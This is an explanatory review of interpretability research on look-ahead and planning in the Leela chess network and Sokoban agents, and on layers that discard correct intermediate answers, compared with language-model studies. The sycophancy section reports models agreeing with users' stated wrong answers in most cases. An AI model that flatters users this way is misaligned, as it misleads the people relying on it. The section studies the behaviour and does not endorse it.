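The third move follows the same order, and the seventh partly does. L12H12 responds to the same patterns whether they come at the start of a line or later. Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances instead of a separate rule for each. In some puzzles, such as those of type 12334, L12H12 doesn't carry information between the squares that this account predicts.

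Leela's look-ahead weakens with distance. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and probes predicted that square only slightly better than they did on a network with random weights. The seventh move is probably close to the limit of what Leela represents. Probes decoded the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares had little direct effect. The replies may influence Leela's choice of move indirectly, or Leela may represent them without using them much.

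The network's design may help explain the limit. The attention head L12H12 runs only once in each pass, so it can't carry information from the fifth move's square to the third's and then carry the result to the first's. In some five-move puzzles, it instead carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. To look further ahead by chaining steps, Leela would need suitable heads in several successive layers.

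Different heads also matter in different positions. L12H12 is most important when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in longer lines without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, no single head stands out. This suggests that the network uses several specialised mechanisms that share some parts, rather than one procedure for every position.

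### Two lines at once

Search requires considering more than one line, so Cruz also tested whether Leela represents alternatives. From Lichess's four million puzzles, he selected 609 in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted the continuation of each line with high confidence. The first and third moves of the two lines, A and B, landed on four different squares.

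Patching the third move's square in line B often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of line A, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers the later consequences of both moves. The effects were small, and the published comparisons for individual patterns used 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Part of this result follows from softmax alone. Suppose A and B are the only plausible moves and have equal logits. Anything that lowers B's logit by 1 raises A's probability from 50% to 73%, even if the computation for A is unchanged. The experiment thus shows that the third move of each line supports the first move of the same line, but not that the layers compare the two lines before the policy head turns the moves' logits into probabilities.

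L12H12 also appears to move information within each line but not between lines. Leela may therefore look ahead along two lines in parallel and compare them only at the softmax. This would be a simple form of search if each logit reflected how good the resulting position is, but closer to matching two patterns at once if the logits reflected only how familiar each line is.

Cruz also composed some positions by hand, because no puzzle in the database offered two different first moves that both led to mate on the player's next turn. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. In one of these positions, the attention head L12H12 still attended mainly to the right squares, but weakly. When Cruz changed the position so that Leela preferred the mating moves, the head attended much more strongly to the right squares. A general search should find short mates in unusual positions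 too. But Leela learns to win, not to win quickly, so if another move also wins, passing over a mate is only weak evidence against search.

Cruz says that his results can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### The case against learned search

A critic objected in the discussion below Jenner and colleagues' online summary of their work that all three of their experiments would give the same results if Leela recognised multi-move patterns.

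The critic judges look-ahead by whether the network generalises. Suppose the training games never included a bishop blocking this mate, but did include bishops moving along diagonals and pieces blocking other checks. A network that looks ahead should combine the two facts and reject the sacrifice when a bishop can reach h6, whereas a network with stored patterns would play the sacrifice anyway.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network could learn how a bishop blocks one particular rook check, any rook check along that file, any rook check at all, or a check by any piece. Each mechanism is more general than the last, and Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle. He regards the attention heads as the best evidence that Leela uses the same mechanisms in many positions. The critic answered that applying even a very broad pattern differs from playing moves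 through and examining the result.

They also discussed a possible experiment in which researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a forced mate exists, but leave one type of mate out of the training data for the second task only. A network that looks ahead could still find the mate by following its own predicted moves. Jenner expected a network to pass if the missing type was narrow, because both predictions would share most of their computation. He was much less sure about a broad type. Success on a narrow type would therefore not settle the dispute.

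In September 2024, the critic published a test using Leela's value head. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, the value head should also give a high probability of winning. If Leela relies on a pattern, it might choose the right move without the value head giving a high probability of winning.

The critic collected 193,704 composed chess problems, which are often more artificial than positions from games. The critic then removed those with unusual rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish and kept only problems with a single winning move, which left 1,895. In 1,274 of these, White can force mate in fewer than ten moves, counting a turn by each side as one move.

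Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. Its performance did not look like that of a program that calculates:

- Longer mates were not harder. Leela solved them more often than short ones.
- When Leela chose the right move, it put White's chance of winning at about 40%, however long the mate was. When it chose a wrong move, the figure was about 30%.
- When White was far behind in material, Leela gave White almost no chance of winning, even in problems where it had found the first move.

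The first result is weaker counterevidence than it seems. As the critic points out, composers of short problems have fewer moves in which to surprise the solver, so they probably choose less natural first moves. Long mates also extend beyond the range that Cruz found, so a network that looks ahead seven turns would not reach the end of a mate in eight.

The 40% figure is harder to explain, because it also applies to short mates. A mate in two takes only three turns, the distance Jenner and colleagues studied. If Leela had represented the mate in most of the problems it solved, its estimate should have been much higher.

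A co-author of the look-ahead study suggested that many of these problems are too hard for Leela, which may have found the first move because it looked natural. The study had tried to exclude such cases by dropping puzzles that the weak network could solve. The critic objected to using this kind of filter in a test of search, because it could look like choosing puzzles to suit the conclusion.

The published version of the look-ahead study contains some evidence on the same point. In its filtered puzzles, patching the third move's square also lowered the value head's estimate of winning. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49 on average, about as much as it lowered the log odds of the correct move. At least in these puzzles, Leela uses the future move both to choose its own move and to evaluate the position.

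The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. The critic accepts that Leela may combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. The study's author thinks it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The evidence fits that view well, since Leela looks a few moves ahead in some tactical positions but shows little sign of a general search that still works in unfamiliar ones.

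### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence of planning is stronger in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied levels on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

Their network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, has three layers. Unlike Leela, it runs all of them three times before each move, using the same weights each time, much as a looped language model repeats its core. Each run is called a tick. The network also keeps its hidden state between moves, so it can continue an earlier plan instead of starting again. It learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of how its actions change the board.

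The researchers looked for a plan spread across the squares. For every square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the player will next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Each probe uses only the 32 numbers the layer holds for that square, so it has just 160 parameters.

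The researchers scored the probes with macro F1, which averages performance over the five answers, because most squares have the answer "never". The probes did far better than ones that used the raw board. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well made little difference, so the network stores each part of the plan on the square it concerns. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with small errors such as a missing arrow.

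### Extending and correcting a plan

Bush and colleagues followed these arrows from tick to tick. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which can be efficient because it replaces one long path with two short ones that meet in the middle.

The network also changes plans that don't work. In one example, it first plans a direct route for a box, then switches to a longer one because the direct route is impossible. In another, it changes which box goes to which target. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but they are individual cases that the researchers interpreted by eye.

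The researchers measured improvement across 1,000 levels by making the player stand still for the first five steps of each, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' score rose over those ticks. This score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the player later does, so the rise shows that the plan gets closer to the final behaviour but doesn't by itself show that the behaviour is good.

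Extra ticks help the network solve more levels. Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network during the first fifth of training and tested each one on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, with and without five steps of waiting. Copies whose plans the probes could decode well also solved more additional levels when given the extra steps, and the relationship was strong. However, many abilities improve together during training, so this relationship could partly be a coincidence of timing.

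Changing the plan gives more direct evidence. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

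| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets, so the gap at layer 1 for boxes is less convincing than the rest. But the researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to fill in the remaining squares itself and then follow them. A simple reaction to the altered square would not explain that.

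Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also found that the network has a plan that affects its behaviour, and could use the plan to predict its actions about 50 steps in advance. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. Fifty steps is much further ahead than the range found in Leela, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because walking down a corridor in Sokoban takes many steps but no decisions, and the game has no opponent whose replies could upset the plan.

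Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network sometimes paced in cycles at the start of a level, using up moves to gain extra computation for its plan without anyone forcing it to wait. They show that training rewarded this behaviour. They also adapted the network to levels much larger than those it was trained on.

The critic found this kind of generalisation missing in Leela. Bush and colleagues likewise give examples of their network forming sensible plans in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and with no player on the board. Such tests are easier to pass in Sokoban than in chess, because a Sokoban plan consists of steps between neighbouring squares and the same few rules apply everywhere.

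Repeating layers suits this kind of problem because weights that extend a path by one square can extend it again at the next tick. Leela has different weights in each layer, so if it needs the same step at several depths, it has to learn that step separately at each one. But repetition within a move isn't essential for planning, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of plans in a DRC network that runs its layers only once per move and in an ordinary residual network trained on Sokoban.

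## Correct answers found midway and lost

A network that looks ahead can still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela ranks the winning move first, but the full model plays something else. They call these forgotten puzzles. Their argument has four steps:

1. An intermediate layer ranks the winning move first.
2. Look-ahead works normally in these positions and supports that move.
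3. The late layers, above all the last feed-forward sublayer, put another move ahead of it.
4. Those layers generally favour safe play, and steering the network away from safety brings the winning move back.

They conclude that learned preferences for safety, which they call safety priors, override solutions that the network has already computed.

The researchers used two sets of puzzles. The general set contains 10,000 Lichess puzzles, of which the full model solves 88.6%. Their figures imply that about 450 of the roughly 1,140 puzzles the full model gets wrong are solved by at least one intermediate layer.

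The larger set comes from the whole Lichess collection. The researchers removed puzzles that a weak network could solve, much as Jenner and colleagues had done, then kept those where the correct first move ranked highest at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They also required the full model to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the same filter and that the full model solves, so forgetting is common among hard tactical puzzles.

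In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. In the larger set the share is 87%, but the filter favours puzzles with sacrifices. The full model replaces the winning move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture, in 68% of the larger set. Nearly half of those puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two.

### Solutions and lucky hits

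Each puzzle gives the network many chances to be right. The lens decodes 15 policies before the final one. If each of them independently picked one of 30 legal moves at random, at least one would find the winning move in about 40% of positions:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{15} \approx 0.40$$

The real policies resemble one another from layer to layer, so they have fewer independent chances to land on the right move. But they also favour certain kinds of moves. Early layers often rank captures first, and about 78% of the right moves in the forgotten set are captures. An early layer could put a queen sacrifice first because the queen takes a pawn, even if that layer doesn't represent the mate that follows.

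To rule out luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the link in head L12H12 from that square to the first move's square lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that gap may exist because the third move is harder to predict in the forgotten puzzles, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on them.

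These experiments measure effects on the final policy, in which the winning move still has some probability. They show that look-ahead supports the move, but not that look-ahead made it rank first at an intermediate layer. To test this, the researchers cut the L12H12 link and decoded the policy after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. They used 2,068 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at that layer and patching had already indicated look-ahead.

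| What the researchers cut | Share of puzzles in which the right move lost its lead |
|---|---|
| The L12H12 link from the third move to the first | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The same link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in both heads | 7.5% |

This is good evidence that look-ahead produces a substantial share of the solutions at layer 13. The researchers consider the shares lower bounds because other heads can also carry information about the third move. However, the right move had a median probability of only 39% in these puzzles, so even a modest disturbance could make another move more probable.

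The test also leaves out most of the 8,648 puzzles in the forgotten set, because the right move leads after layer 13 in only 3,781 of them. L12H12 can't have caused a lead that appeared only at layer 11 or earlier, because that head had not yet run. Some of those early leads could be due to chance.

The value head's estimates are another reason for doubt. Its average winning probability is 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the winning move is played, its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. If the network had computed the win in advance, the first estimate should arguably have been higher.

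Sandmann and colleagues reply that the value of a position depends on the moves a player will choose from it. For a policy $\pi$, the value of position $s$ is the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by the probability of each move $m$:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

Computed with Leela's own policy, this average gives a winning probability of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The winning move, which has an average policy probability of 16.9%, contributes more than half of that.

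The two heads therefore agree, but this doesn't fully resolve the doubt. The value head was trained on games in which search chose the moves, and search finds the winning move in nearly all these puzzles. By that standard, the value head's estimate is much too low. The last layer may have affected both heads' outputs, or the network may not have represented the position as winning at any layer. Applying the value head to the output of layer 13 would help to distinguish these explanations.

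### What the last layer loses and gains

The researchers decoded the policy between the two sublayers of layer 14 to locate the loss more precisely. After the attention sublayer, the policy still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so the feed-forward sublayer must have displaced the right move in those. The share was 43.7% after layer 13, which suggests that the last attention sublayer often helps the right move before the feed-forward sublayer removes it.

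Part of the result follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. Every forgotten puzzle is wrong at the end, so any that is right one step earlier must go wrong in the last step. The solved puzzles show the opposite selection:

| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Right move leads after layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| Right move leads in the full model | 0% | 100% |
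| Its median probability after layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Its median probability in the full model | 15.9% | 79.5% |

Even on these puzzles, layer 14 gains more correct answers (about 5,500) than it loses (about 3,800). It also added almost 600 Elo points in the tournament between layers.

"Override" is also too strong a word for the typical case. In the median forgotten puzzle, the probability of the right move falls from 26% to 16%, so the network was not confident in it at layer 13 either. In many forgotten puzzles, the last layer may have switched from the right move to a wrong one that was almost as probable.

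### Do late layers favour safety?

Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer favours, using Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of the engine. Its evaluation consists of hand-written terms for concepts such as king safety and threats. For a concept $c$, they calculated how much each legal move changes its value, then averaged the changes using the layer's move probabilities:

$$\Delta c_l = \sum_m \pi_l(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

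In 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats or expose the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This trend could reflect a preference for safety or better chess. A blunder often gives the opponent new threats, so a layer that blunders less will score as safer even if it has no general tendency to avoid risk. The shift happens mostly in the layers where playing strength increases, so the averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

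### Steering away from safety

The researchers then changed the preference directly. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in the residual stream that most increases the full model's preference for the concept. They averaged it over positions and squares to get one unit vector $v$, and added a multiple of it to all 64 squares:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the stream's vectors at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the preference.

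The best result came from making Leela less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13, with a strength of $\alpha = -0.5$. On puzzles the researchers had not used to choose the strength, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Over the whole general set, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and lost 129 it had previously solved. The same setting restored 71.7% of the larger forgotten set, which the researchers had not used to choose it either.

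Several controls support a specific role for safety:

- Fifty random directions, with their strengths chosen in the same way, did much less well.
- The researchers split the general set in half 200 times and picked the best concept, layer and strength on one half. A safety-related concept won every time.
- Some concepts might simply mark checks, captures or sacrifices. Concepts more closely tied to such moves did steer better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety concepts worked better than this relationship predicts.

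Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well, solving 92.1% of the puzzles. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that it recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to its normal path through the intermediate layers. About three quarters of the gain in the move's log odds came in the last layer. Early steering thus mainly stopped the last layer from demoting the move, rather than producing a stronger solution midway.

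The experiment shows that a preference for safety affects the outcome, but it does not show that the network had already found the solutions. Puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive, and in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles the first move is a check, a capture or a sacrifice. Steering a network towards such moves would therefore solve more puzzles even if it had computed nothing about the line of play.

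Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Combined with the totals, this means that about 280 of the 519 gains were forgotten puzzles, while the other 240 or so, almost half, did not come from recovering a visible midway answer. The success rate was higher among the general set's forgotten puzzles, at 62.4%, as the researchers' account predicts. But in many of them the right move had already come close to being chosen, so less steering would have been enough.

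Steering Leela on puzzles with quiet, defensive solutions, or in whole games, would be a sharper test. If the late layers' bias toward cautious moves helps in most positions and hurts only in rare ones, steering against it should make Leela play worse overall.

### What training would have rewarded

The policy is trained to match the search's output, so if the search favored safe moves in these positions, the final policy would be correctly reproducing its training target. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate Leela's training data. The search made a median of 861 visits per forgotten puzzle.

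The winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy after layer 13 had a lower training loss than the final policy. If these positions had occurred in training, which they probably never did, the target would have taught the network to play the winning move.

This is among the strongest parts of the argument, because it shows that the final answers are errors by Leela's own training standard. However, the network learned to lower its average loss, and the last layer does that even on the puzzles:

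| Average loss in nats | After layer 13 | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.72 | 2.22 |
| Solved puzzles | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Both sets together | 1.21 | 0.98 |

That pattern fits a rule of thumb that usually helps and sometimes fails. It doesn't identify the rule as one about safety.

Search corrects most of the damage when Leela plays as a complete engine. The researchers gave it different numbers of positions to search, and compared the normal policy with the one decoded after layer 13. These are the shares of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the right first move:

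| Positions searched | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's policy | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Layer 13's policy | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |

A low policy probability for the winning move delays the search in finding it but rarely prevents it, because the value head usually gives a high value to the position after that move. The last layer's advantage on solved puzzles also fades quickly, since layer 13's policy solves 98.6% of them with a search of only eight positions.

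Forgotten puzzles appear in T82 and in four other Leela networks, which have 10 or 15 layers and widths from 256 to 768. Some forgetting is almost inevitable in any network whose top choice changes between layers, because a few of the changes will be for the worse. The researchers ran the look-ahead and steering experiments only on T82, so the other networks may forget for different reasons.

### False examples in a language model's prompt

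Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) report the best-known language-model parallel in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models a prompt with up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item. In the false version, every class was given another class's label, so all sports might be labeled as animals. They tested 11 models on 14 text datasets and decoded each layer with the logit lens.

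Accuracy was similar with true and false examples in the early layers, but after a certain depth it kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Stopping after layer 16 gave better accuracy than the full model on all but one dataset. Llama 2 7B was more accurate at layer 19 than at its final layer on all 14 datasets.

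Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of the late layers, setting their outputs to zero. With false examples, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Full model | Without late attention | Without late feed-forward sublayers | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

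The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the effect is clear in GPT-J, smaller in GPT2-XL and undetectable in GPT-NeoX. Nearly all of the effect in GPT-J comes from attention, while in Leela most of it comes from the last feed-forward sublayer.

The researchers traced part of the effect to individual heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item and copy them. Removing five such heads from GPT-J closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false prompts, with little loss on true ones. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the five copying heads on a separate toy task, so the result doesn't come from fitting the choice to the 14 datasets.

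The model does lose a correct midway answer, and the evidence for the cause is more specific than it is for Leela. It is less clear that the final answer is an error, because all the examples in the prompt follow the same false rule, and a model that has learned to continue text should predict that the next label will follow it too.

In another experiment that fits this interpretation, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the letters A and B, and the early layers no longer did better than chance. The early layers seem to use the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the late layers add the prompt's own rule. The search experiment ruled out a similar defence of Leela's final answer.

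### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied it in seven models with around seven billion parameters each. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, always naming a wrong option. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and each agreed at least 46.6% of the time.

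In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used the logit lens to score the correct option and the user's option at each layer. The score places an option's logit between the lowest and highest of the four:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

Neither option had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the model began to favour the correct option if the user gave no opinion, and the user's option if the user gave one.

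Wang and colleagues write that with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference" for the correct answer. Despite the study's title, the opinion seems to prevent the right answer from forming rather than override one the model had already found. An average could hide individual questions on which the right answer led for a few layers, but these results don't show such cases.

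Another weakness of the score is that it removes all information about confidence. Logits of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give the same four scores as 1, 5, 9 and 13. Answer letters can also distort measurements. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which steered models towards or away from sycophancy, found that at some layers its two-option measure mostly reflected an effect on the letters themselves.

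Wang and colleagues also patched activations between prompts with and without the opinion. Patching in one direction cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and patching in the other raised it. But they patched layer 32, the last layer, whose output largely determines the answer. Patching there would change the answer whatever had caused the sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show that the cause lies in the late layers.

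A prior like Leela's could be at work, such as a learned expectation that people who state an answer are usually right. If so, experts should have more influence than beginners. Wang and colleagues found that the user's stated expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points in any model. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that their prompts described competence rather than a recognised position. When it used institutional roles that suited the subject, it found that agreement depended strongly on the user's authority.

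### Other answers that late layers suppress

The closest match to Leela's last feed-forward sublayer comes from letter counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that probes could decode the correct character count from language models that gave a wrong one. The logit lens showed later layers pushing the correct number down. Nearly all of the drop came from the last layer's feed-forward sublayer, which removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability, though results varied widely over about 100 samples. The early count also came from a probe, so it may not have been an answer in the way Leela's top move is.

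An earlier study of GPT-2, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), points to the same sublayer. It examined how the smallest GPT-2 names a country's capital. The model's last layer reduced the probability of correct answers, which the researchers interpret as a defence against overconfidence. When they subtracted an estimate of the constant part of what the last feed-forward sublayer adds, the suppression weakened. They describe the sublayer as preferring "safe" predictions, meaning that it hedges between possible tokens. They call their hypothesis anecdotal because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family.

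Factual errors can help test whether a general preference is the cause. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied questions that models answered wrongly even though the right answer could be decoded from an intermediate layer. This pattern appeared with three decoders and held up against a randomised control.

The researchers edited the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to strengthen the suppressed right answer. The model then produced the answer's first token in 84.6% of the failures, but the whole answer was correct in only 38.0%. The edit adds support for the right answer to each question, whereas steering in Leela applies one fixed direction to every puzzle.

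The models' wrong answers tended to be common words, as one would expect from a prior, but removing the direction associated with word frequency rarely restored the correct answer. In Leela, counteracting the suspected preference recovered the solutions to most of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers also withdrew an earlier claim that models fall into distinct types of failure, because it was based on a distorted readout.

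Results on questions with negation, like those on false examples, suggest that attention in later layers causes models to lose correct answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards in six models. The best starting layer was past the midpoint in all six, and gave between 64% and 69% accuracy on negated questions. Decoding the best layer with the logit lens gave only 54% to 62%, so the feed-forward sublayers that follow may help turn the answer into a usable form. Both ranges are optimistic because they use the best layer for each model.

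Late suppression can also be useful. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a 28-layer model not to say a certain word. The word's probability rose until about layer 25, then fell when the model obeyed and kept rising when it disobeyed. Stopping the model early to recover a "hidden" answer would therefore have produced the forbidden word.

Not every wrong answer replaces a right one. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips that a model identified correctly from the recording but wrongly from its own written caption. When the model used the captions, the wrong idea usually became dominant at about the depth where right answers normally first appear, and the model never revised it. The captions had left out the decisive detail, so the later layers probably had no correct answer to lose.

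## What a comparison of chess and language can show

Chess networks and language models both change their answers from layer to layer, and both can lose a correct answer before the output. In the August 2025 version of their study, Sandmann and colleagues argued that language models converge smoothly on a prediction, while Leela keeps reordering its moves until the late layers. If this difference comes from the game itself, chess may require a kind of computation that ordinary text doesn't. But Leela and a typical language model also differ in their architecture, their training and the way researchers measure them.

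### The GPT-2 comparison

The direct test used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each layer's ranking of the possible outputs matched the final ranking. For Leela, the researchers ranked moves in 1,000 positions from games between chess engines. For language, they ran GPT-2 small, large and XL on text from the Pile and ranked only the tokens that reached the top 100 at some layer, which leaves out most of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. Tau rose almost linearly with depth in GPT-2, but stayed low until the late layers in Leela.

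Sandmann and colleagues have since changed the study's title, and its main argument is now about forgotten puzzles. The current version reports Leela's tau on 10,000 positions but omits the comparison with GPT-2. They still write that Leela's preferences don't converge smoothly, but they now say that a study of one domain can't separate the effects of chess, of Post-LN and of neural networks in general, and that a comparison with Pre-LN language models would help.

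### What a straight line in tau means

A nearly linear rise in tau looks like steady refinement, but random changes produce almost the same curve. Suppose each of $L$ layers adds an independent random number to every option's logit, always from the same normal distribution. The logits after $l$ layers then have a correlation of $\sqrt{l/L}$ with the final ones, and for normally distributed values tau follows from the correlation:

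$$\tau_l = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{l}{L}}$$

| Share of layers run | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau with the final order | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The ranking approaches the final one only because the final logits include everything the earlier layers added. An almost straight line is therefore weak evidence that each layer improves an estimate, since the layers may only be contributing similar amounts to the final logits.

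The same process can produce a late climb if the layers contribute different amounts. The share of the final logits' variance present after layer $l$ then replaces $l/L$. If Leela's layers up to layer 11 supplied 10% of that variance, tau would be about 0.20 at that point and would rise to 1 over the last three layers. Leela's last feed-forward sublayer makes an unusually large addition to the stream, so the two curves could differ mostly because the late updates differ in size.

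Size alone can't explain why Leela's tau is negative in the early layers, though. Let $z_l$ be the logits after layer $l$ and $r_l$ what the later layers add to them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_l, z_L) = \mathrm{Var}(z_l) + \mathrm{Cov}(z_l, r_l)$$

The variance is positive, so the left side is negative only if the later layers more than cancel the early preferences. The negative values are therefore better evidence than the long stretch of low values that Leela reverses its preferences. This argument treats the stream as a plain sum, although Leela's normalisations also rescale the early part.

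### Which options the ranking includes

A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, whereas the GPT-2 test could include more than a thousand tokens. Having fewer options makes individual measurements noisier but doesn't change the average tau between two unrelated rankings, which is zero for any number of options. Two random rankings of 30 moves have a tau with a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for 1,000 tokens, and averaging over 1,000 positions removes most of that noise.

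How researchers select the options matters more. An option that only one early layer ranks highly is low in the final layer's ranking, so including it lowers tau. If an early layer and the final layer have no top-five moves in common, and the order is otherwise random, they rank all 25 pairs with one move from each top five in opposite orders. In a ranking of 20 moves, this lowers tau by 25/190, or 0.13. In a ranking of 1,300 tokens, the most that GPT-2 small could supply from its input and 12 layers, the same effect lowers tau by only about 0.01.

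This kind of selection could therefore make Leela look more erratic than GPT-2, but it can't explain much of the difference. Sandmann and colleagues got nearly the same curve when they included all legal moves as when they included only those that reach some layer's top five.

Word frequency could also raise GPT-2's values. Common tokens outrank rare ones in almost any passage, so a layer that represented only how common each token is would already agree somewhat with the final ranking. Individual chess moves don't have such stable ranks, because moving a rook from e1 to e5 can win one game and lose another. Researchers could test for the effect of word frequency by comparing each layer's ranking with the final ranking for an unrelated passage. If the agreement were almost as high as with the final ranking for the same passage, little of it would depend on what that passage says.

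### Normalisation and the choice of GPT-2

If Post-LN causes late reordering, a Post-LN language model should also reorder late, and a Pre-LN chess network should settle earlier. The best evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared two small language models that differed only in normalisation. The late layers mattered most in the Post-LN model and much less in the Pre-LN one. But they measured the damage from removing layers, not changes in ranking.

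GPT-1 gives some evidence on the other side. It uses Post-LN, yet He and Su found the same regular progress in it as in later Pre-LN models. This evidence is weak because their test predicts a token's number in the vocabulary, which is a poor substitute for the output distribution. The question is open in chess because no Pre-LN version of Leela exists, according to Sandmann and colleagues.

Normalisation also affects the readout. A vector from a middle layer of GPT-2 passes through one normalisation before the output head, while one from Leela's layer 5 passes through 18, each with its own learned scales. If the repeated normalisation distorts early preferences, tau will be too low in Leela's early layers even if those layers already represent good moves.

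The logit lens also works much better on GPT-2 than on several later models. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the lens's top token rarely matched the model's final top token before the last fifth of the layers. By that measure, these newer models also seem to settle late, but a trained lens matched the final top token more than half the time in the middle layers.

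The smooth curve may thus be partly a property of GPT-2, a 2019 model family with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. Matching the top token isn't the same as tau, so researchers would have to repeat the ranking test on newer models. They could use both kinds of lens on both chess and language, though a trained lens can hide real disagreement with the final output.

### Answers, tokens and training targets

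Another possible cause is that Leela chooses from a small set of answers. If so, a language model should behave more like Leela when a task limits its options, and some do. On four-option questions, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that a Qwen model's accuracy jumped at a single late layer. Gupta and colleagues found that the allowed answers kept changing order in the second half of their models' layers. Such late changes may partly come from converting an answer into its letter, which chess doesn't require.

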